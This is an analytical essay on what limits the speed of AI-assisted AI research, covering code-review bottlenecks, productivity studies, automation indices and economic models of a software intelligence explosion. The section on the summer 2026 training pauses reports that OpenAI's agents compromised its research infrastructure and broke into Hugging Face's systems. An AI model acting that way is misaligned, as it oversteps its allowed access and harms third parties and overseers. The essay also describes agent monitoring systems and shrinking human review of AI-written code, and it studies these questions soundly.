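Companies that build AI models also use them to write their own code, and since 2025 some have published figures on this. Researchers have studied ordinary software companies over the same period, often in more depth. These sources make it fairly clear which work the models have taken over, but it is harder to tell what now limits the speed of AI research.

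Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model learns arithmetic faster if its training data begins with short problems. She first has to decide whether the idea is worth testing. Someone then writes the code that sorts the data and measures the results, and the training runs occupy accelerators for hours or weeks. Afterwards she judges whether any difference is real and would hold in a much larger model. If the company uses the idea in its next model, a safety team tests that model for dangerous abilities before release.

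OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's agents using a similar list of phases from the research institute Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The list has no separate phase for safety testing, although safety problems halted part of OpenAI's training in the summer of 2026.

### Code and review at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts only lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Company leaders who include scripts and experimental code put the share at 90% or more. A spokesperson put it at 70% to 90% in January 2026 (Fortune 2026), but the definitions may differ.

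The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

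Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have taken on. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic used part of the speedup to do more work, as Gustafson's scientists did, so it is harder to tell how much sooner the original work gets done.

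Engineers still have to review the code that models write, and Anthropic reports that this review has become a new bottleneck, which it calls a signature of Amdahl's law. A Claude model now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot's website. The company gives no figures for false alarms, which also take up engineers' time, or for how long changes wait for a human reviewer.

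### A company that set out to double its output

Better measurements of code review come from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that colleagues can review before it joins the main version.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

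The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then divided out the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.25 instead of 1.5. This estimate depends heavily on the details of the comparison.

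| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, uncorrected | 2.09× |
| Change within each developer, at April 2026 usage | 1.72× |
| The same, allowing for company-wide changes in each month | 1.46× |
| Average effect of adoption, against developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14× to 1.18× |

He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The results in the last row are statistically weak, and they argue that the methods behind it attribute to the passage of time gains that grew as developers used AI more. Because the tools were not assigned at random, He and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size. They also could not separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. When they added a fictitious model release for August 2025, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

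The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). The number with a written human comment grew roughly 1.7 times, about as much as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer therefore commented about as often as before but approved far more changes without commenting.

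Review capacity had become scarce, but this did not limit output, because the company stopped requiring review. Amdahl's formula assumes that every part of the job is done. When people did review the code, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out defects that surface later or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools because it did not limit their use and had many new repositories (separately stored collections of code). Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

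Human attention to public AI research code has declined similarly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written pull requests than of the others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per thousand lines fell for both groups.

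Part of that fall may come from larger changes, because three comments on a change twice as long are half as many comments per line. The researchers could also identify AI-written code only by the traces that tools leave, so they probably counted some of it as human. They found such traces in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period.

Companies disagree about whether people should review code written by AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others want people to stay involved and accountable at every step of review.

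### From code to released software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to see when each adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

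The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted all three generations of tools, relative to the matched developers. The three generations are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| Measure | Relative to matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8× |
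| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the step before it, X, with fresh human effort, H. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more X makes up for a shortage of H. With equal weights, one step looks like this:

Y = (½ X^ρ + ½ H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

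They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If H stays at 1, doubling X from 1 to 2 raises Y by 21%. Raising X tenfold raises Y by 26%, which is almost the most that any amount of X can achieve. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

Counting releases understates the gain if developers put more into each one. But data from app marketplaces are consistent with the release counts. More new apps appeared on most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's, while total use of apps in their first three months did not rise. The researchers cannot tell whether the added apps are poor or whether users take time to find them.

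The matching removes differences in past activity, but developers still chose when to adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues checked their method on coding tools without AI and compared their autocomplete results with field experiments. Their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, which includes nearly all the code at an AI laboratory. The laboratory's product is also a model, and improving it may take only a few good changes to its training code.

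### Choosing questions and judging results

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents and doesn't mean that agents could replace three researchers.

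OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

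The intervention figure also has limits. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. An intervention may mean that the agent made a mistake, or only that the researcher changed her mind. An agent that needs one short correction can still save the researcher most of a day.

OpenAI's agents have eased one human bottleneck. Researchers used to bring problems with their experiments to colleagues' office hours or post them in an internal help channel. Attendance and posts have fallen, and one team has stopped holding its sessions. This may have saved more time than colleagues spent helping, because a researcher could wait a day for a five-minute answer.

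To test models' judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers took a wrong turn during an investigation, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's step with the researcher's. It preferred the model's step in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

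These figures show progress from one model to the next, but they don't show that models choose better than researchers, since Anthropic picked the 129 moments because researchers had made mistakes in them. The grader was also a Claude model, so it may have favored answers that resemble its own.

Agents can outperform people when the target is clear. Anthropic had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

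Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no fixed target. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, and asked the original researchers to grade the agents' work. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for experiments.

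The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with almost no technical help. Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

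One agent spent just over a third of its budget for model use, and the other spent about 40%. AI reviewers named many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It may reject every paper, but there was no good paper available to test this.

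Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But they used only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The researchers also don't know how much of the work at a leading laboratory is open-ended. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. If that is right, poor judgment slows AI research less than the two rejected papers suggest.

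### What Anthropic's 26% measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that this level covered 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above "collaborates", the next level down, at which the model does large pieces under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

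According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how large a part Claude played. The ratings may therefore be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own role.

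Even perfectly accurate ratings would not be enough to calculate the speedup. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time, the 26% that Claude leads now takes a tenth as long, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. If the 64% in the "collaborates" category takes half as long, research goes 2.2 times as fast. If it takes only a sixth less time, research goes 1.5 times as fast. The speedup depends more on the time saved in collaboration, which the index does not measure, than on the 26%.

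OpenAI likewise expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because tasks that are hard to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI learned that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. They had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, and some remained on hold.

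On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the top level in the company's risk rules. Astra then had to run in more secure research environments. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of safe behavior throughout training, instead of testing safety only at the end.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for regulation and a broader slowdown. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules, and that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems as its own employees have.

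Safety work at Anthropic has much the same problem as code review. At any time in August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform. A monitoring system checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' past work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Raj adds that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing.

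### Compute for experiments

An experiment needs time on hardware no matter how quickly someone writes its code, so faster coding agents can lengthen the queue for accelerators. They can also lengthen a chip team's queue for layout tools.

OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, so the record could reflect better agents, more hardware or both.

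The restrictions on Astra provide more direct evidence. In the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. By these figures, the other models were already using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. If there had been plenty of hardware, more of the freed capacity would have sat idle.

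This shows that researchers wanted more compute than they had, but not how much faster they would have progressed with it. Teams tend to use whatever capacity they receive, and the new experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced. The evidence also covers only one kind of training at one company over one week.

Agents can ease the shortage by reducing the compute that experiments need. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real training speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was. Agents also use accelerators, as the spending of OpenAI's researchers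 shows.

Neither company's report includes the timestamps and dependencies that Wang wants chip teams to keep. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a typical project at these laboratories waits longest for reviewers, for accelerators or for someone to decide what to try next.

### How far the comparison with chip verification goes

In both chip design and AI research, software made it faster to produce a design or program than to verify that it was correct. Companies in both fields then automated part of the checking. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may overlook the same errors again. Wang sees much the same risk in agents that write their own tests.

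A chip company that skips checks may need a respin, which takes months, so it has a strong reason to let verification delay the tapeout. But a software company can usually undo a bad change within hours. He and colleagues' company could therefore let nearly a third of its changes through without human review and still meet its target. For most software, then, review limits the pace only while managers require it.

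Verification engineers also have a specification, however incomplete, to test a design against. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no comparable standard for judging whether a finding was important or whether a failed experiment had been a fair test. More computing power for checks helped Intel, but it would not have given the agents such a standard.

A faulty chip design does no harm in a simulator, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so a laboratory has to run some safety checks before a model is finished. The checks become more demanding as the models improve, as they did for Astra. Chip designers have also faced new requirements since they began checking power management and security features, but those came from customers and physics, while OpenAI's came from what its own models could do.

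## Models of AI research in which some tasks stay slow

Chip designers ran their software on ever faster chips, but synthesis tools did not develop their own successors. An AI model that writes research code helps build its successor, which may then take over more of the research. Amdahl's formula treats the slow part of a job as fixed, so it cannot describe a job whose slow part shrinks as the work goes on. Economists have built models that can, and in most of them they hold the number of researchers and accelerators constant to examine whether AI progress could still keep speeding up, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

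### How far AI can stretch a fixed team

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many small tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest. The symbol σ stands for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the quantity that Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for the steps of software development. Tadepalli considers only values below 1, at which the scarcest work matters most. If a team of L researchers divides its time as well as possible, research output cannot exceed

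L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

even with unlimited AI labor.

If AI does 90% of research tasks instantly, all the researchers can move to the remaining 10%, and each of those tasks gets ten times as much attention as before. The gain in output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportion and output rises tenfold, the limit given by Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the effort spent on each task, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. The automated tasks add nothing to that average because the effort on them is effectively unlimited, and the remaining tenth adds 0.1 × 1/10, or 0.01, so output rises a hundredfold. In this case a laboratory gains more than tenfold by doing much more of the automated work for each human decision, for example by running many more analyses on every question a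 researcher picks.

No laboratory has unlimited AI labor, so the table applies Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5 to limited amounts, measured relative to the size of the human team. Output is scaled so that the team alone produces 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor 10× the team | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

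When half the tasks are automated, increasing AI labor beyond ten times the team's labor adds almost nothing to output. When AI labor is ten times the team's, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% also adds almost nothing, because the same AI labor has to cover more tasks. Output grows a lot only when AI labor and the automated share both increase.

The cap rises from 100 when AI can do 90% of tasks to 10,000 at 99% and a million at 99.9%, and disappears only when AI can do every task. Until then, the pace of research depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to humans shrinks.

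### Baumol's cost disease

The idea that slow tasks hold back the whole goes back at least to 1967, when the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it.

Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on writing code and on judging results, and AI then makes code ten times cheaper. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0, the laboratory buys as much of each as before, and judging takes 91% of its spending. At σ = 0.5 it buys somewhat more code, and judging takes 76%. At σ = 1 the split stays even. At σ = 2 it buys so much more code that judging falls to 9%. Judging takes more than half of spending only when σ is below 1.

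Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's point to automation. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The economy approaches full automation, yet it grows at a steady rate. The owners of machines end up with only about a third of all income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

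They also found that automation spreads a fixed stock of machines more thinly, which is why the 90% and 99% rows of the table start at the same figure. They conclude that the same forces can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas. But their example takes the pace of automation as given, whereas in AI research it depends partly on the research itself. They write that economists do not know enough to model what determines that pace.

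### Two conditions for accelerating progress

In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate if the cap that these tasks place on its speed rises fast enough and AI labor grows fast enough to reach it.

Each improvement takes more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Tadepalli therefore defines two returns to each doubling of cumulative research. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labor doubles on the same hardware, and the capability return is the number of times the cap doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1.

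To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold), which gives 1.07. For the capability return, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the time skilled people needed for METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability return is 3.45 with σ at 0.61. It would be about 1.35, still above 1, with σ at 0, the value that gives Amdahl's cap.

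All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them from the ranges in the literature. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return did in 37%, and only the efficiency return did in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

An explosion is also slow when the return is only slightly above 1. If research output grows in proportion to AI labor and parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work, a return of 1.07 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the one before. After 15 doublings, with about 30,000 times as much AI labor, progress would be twice as fast as at the start. With a return of 1.5, each doubling would take 21% less time, and with a return of 0.7 it would take 35% more.

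The estimates of efficiency growth differ most. One, based on the prices of openly available models, is 3.2-fold a year, which would give a return of 1.36. Another, which includes only gains that don't depend on model size, is about 9% a year, for a return of 0.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

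The capability estimate looks safer but depends on the strong assumption that only length makes a task hard, so that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents began making poor judgments long before they ran out of money or time, and a longer horizon on well-defined software tasks may not fix that. Tadepalli also leaves out the accelerators that experiments need.

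### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, counts human effort instead of research output. A task consists of many small decisions. For a share ν of them, the novel ones, the agent cannot guess what the person wants, so the person has to say. People also divide the work into pieces, check the results and correct errors. If each of these grows with the number of decisions E, then

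human effort = (ν + c) × E

where c covers dividing, checking and correcting. A better agent lowers c, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

Liang illustrates this with simulations. In one, 30% of the decisions are novel, and human effort comes to 0.84 units per decision. A much better agent, which makes fewer mistakes and catches most of them itself, lowers this to 0.36, but 0.30 of that is the person explaining the novel decisions, which the better agent does not reduce. The simulations use the model's assumptions, so they do not test it. Liang acknowledges that the linear growth is "essentially bookkeeping".

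Liang also points out that small errors accumulate quickly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch at least 80% reliable, a person has to check the work every 22 steps. Liang takes this as further support for the linear rule, which it is if the agent's reliability stays fixed. But an agent that is right 99.9% of the time can go 223 steps between checks. If each tenfold drop in errors takes developers about the same effort, as Liang assumes, the human effort spent on checking could shrink quickly.

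The model's main weakness is its assumption that the novel share, ν, stays constant throughout a task. An agent that learns what the person wants as it works would ask less often over time. If the novel share were inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, human effort would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail. A person may also settle a thousand small decisions with one instruction, which breaks the assumption that decisions are independent.

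People can also choose to check less, as reviewers did at the company He and colleagues studied. Liang allows for this by making the effort of checking depend on how much people trust the agent, but that trust may be misplaced.

Liang's and Tadepalli's results are consistent. Better agents save a fixed fraction of human effort if the share of novel decisions stays fixed, but the savings keep growing if that share shrinks from one AI model to the next. We can't tell from either result which case describes AI research, because that depends on whether new AI models get better at the decisions that are novel today.

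### Compute as the scarce input

If AI could do every task that people do, Tadepalli's cap would disappear, but experiments would still need accelerators. Skeptics of an explosion argue that a fixed stock of accelerators would eventually slow progress, however many clever agents were designing the experiments, because researchers have to run experiments to find out what works and good ideas get harder to find.

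Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, answers a version of this argument from Epoch AI. Epoch pointed to American manufacturing, where economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. If the same figure held between thinking and compute in AI research, a software explosion would soon slow down and stop. The table shows the maximum speed of progress, relative to today's, if thinking is unlimited, compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weights.

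| Elasticity of substitution σ | Fastest possible progress |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1 | No limit |

Economists' estimates of σ for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives ceilings between 2 and 100. Forethought argues that σ is probably higher in AI research. Factory data cover changes of about a factor of two in the number of workers per machine, while an intelligence explosion would increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. The data also don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Economists find higher values over decades than over a year or two, perhaps because companies reorganize to use whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI researchers might reorganize within weeks.

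Davidson's most telling argument is that researchers need compute to run experiments, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same hardware. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments close to the size of the largest runs has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size count and that their number is fixed. It is not conclusive, because the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for some of the loss.

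Davidson also thinks ceilings below 10 are implausible because unlimited talent could save compute in many ways, such as running smaller experiments or stopping bad ones early, and only one of them has to work. This is his judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers. He puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Taking compute bottlenecks into account, he estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

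Forethought adds that the exact value of σ within this range matters little early in an explosion, but the formula supports this only in part. With 1,000 times as much thinking as today, progress would be 32 times as fast at σ = 1 and 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. At σ = 0.71, it drops from 6 to about 3 if compute accounts for two thirds of research output at the margin, and rises to about 16 if compute accounts for one third. A laboratory short of good researchers today therefore has more to gain from AI than one short of accelerators.

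Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and compute per employee grew more than in proportion. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make thinking and compute good substitutes.

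Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research progress depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive, because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Their estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking is useless without more large experiments. If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion requires only that the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would also set one off. They find this implausible.

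Neither estimate is reliable. The high one depends on how the price of compute is calculated, and an alternative calculation gives 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but within the margin of error. The low one has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute and set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. As a result, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data. The regression also has training compute on both sides, and the result mostly reflects how the number of employees moved with prices.

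The ratio of one to three came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings as inconclusive.

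Compute may also limit progress because some algorithms help only in large models. Better algorithms might therefore no longer help a laboratory that stopped enlarging its training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that progress in algorithms has favored large models. But researchers may have looked for such algorithms because their companies were enlarging the models, and with fixed compute they might look for others.

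### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They ask how much an improvement in AI contributes to the next one and multiply the steps of the loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

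They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Based on past models, tripling effective training compute seems to add about seven points, which makes the last factor about 6.5. They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

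Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain by taking the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview and assuming that AI gave no speedup in February 2025. Claude's score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken a roughly tenfold speedup. The researchers think even fourfold is very likely too high, and they note that speeding up people's work raises research effort by less, because that effort also includes compute.

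The 9% is an average over a period in which AI rapidly became more useful. If the first ten points made research 1.25 times as fast and the last six made it another 3.2 times as fast, the total would still be fourfold, but each of the last six would have made research 21% faster, well above the threshold. The figures also mix two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

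The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, based on the training of language models up to 2023. They also cite an estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold about 7%, so their 9% would exceed it. Another estimate they cite, that efficiency grows 2.5 times a year, would raise the threshold to 18%. Research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would raise it further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

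Even a loop above the threshold may produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot. By Amdahl's formula, making the first process 100 times as efficient cuts the total cost by just under half, and further gains in that process save almost nothing more. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

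AI might also get much better at optimization whose results computers can check automatically, while improving slowly at everything else. Research on algorithms would then speed up with little effect on the economy.

However, compute can grow. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more accelerators, and the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to work more slowly than the one through better algorithms. It also depends on building sites and electricity, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

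### What full automation would require

Each new chip design tool automated one kind of work, so each new limiting stage needed different software, which could take years to reach production. A general AI system might shorten or remove that wait. Claude already writes and reviews code at Anthropic, and a new model can improve at both at once. If one system could take over each limiting task as it appeared, the automated share in Tadepalli's model would rise across all tasks with every generation.

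The laboratory could then run copies of a model, and would no longer have to find people with a particular skill or persuade them to use new tools, as Intel had to. But AI would have to take over every task, including the ones that take little time today. If people kept 1% of the tasks and σ were 0, research could go at most 100 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers would also run into ideas that are harder to find and inputs that stay scarce. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Tadepalli considers his own model unsuitable for the fully automated case. Davidson and Houlden start from full automation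 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

AI research most resembles chipmaking when it runs experiments. A factory takes about three months to manufacture a chip, however quickly the engineers designed it. In a hypothetical research project, a researcher spends four days designing and coding an experiment, waits five days for a training run and analyzes the result in a day. An agent that did the design, coding and analysis instantly would cut the cycle from ten days to five. If the agent could also learn as much from a run a fifth as long, the cycle would take one day. Confirming every fifth result with a full-length run would raise the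 average to two days, making research five times as fast as it was originally.

The agents' speed of thought therefore matters less than how much the small runs reveal. An emulator similarly stands in for a finished chip and also misses some faults. An improvement that works in a small AI model can likewise disappear in a large one, as partly happened with the agents' solution to Anthropic's supervision problem.

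Some safety checks can't be hurried either. To learn how a model behaves over weeks of unsupervised work, a laboratory has to watch it for weeks or accept a shorter test that might miss something. Running many copies at once speeds up testing only for problems that show up early.

People may also keep some tasks for themselves after AI becomes able to do them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI could do by itself and research that it does by itself, since regulation or slow adoption can keep people involved. For example, if a company or regulator requires a person to approve each large training run, approval remains a human task regardless of what AI can do, and the rule limits the pace of research for as long as it is in force.
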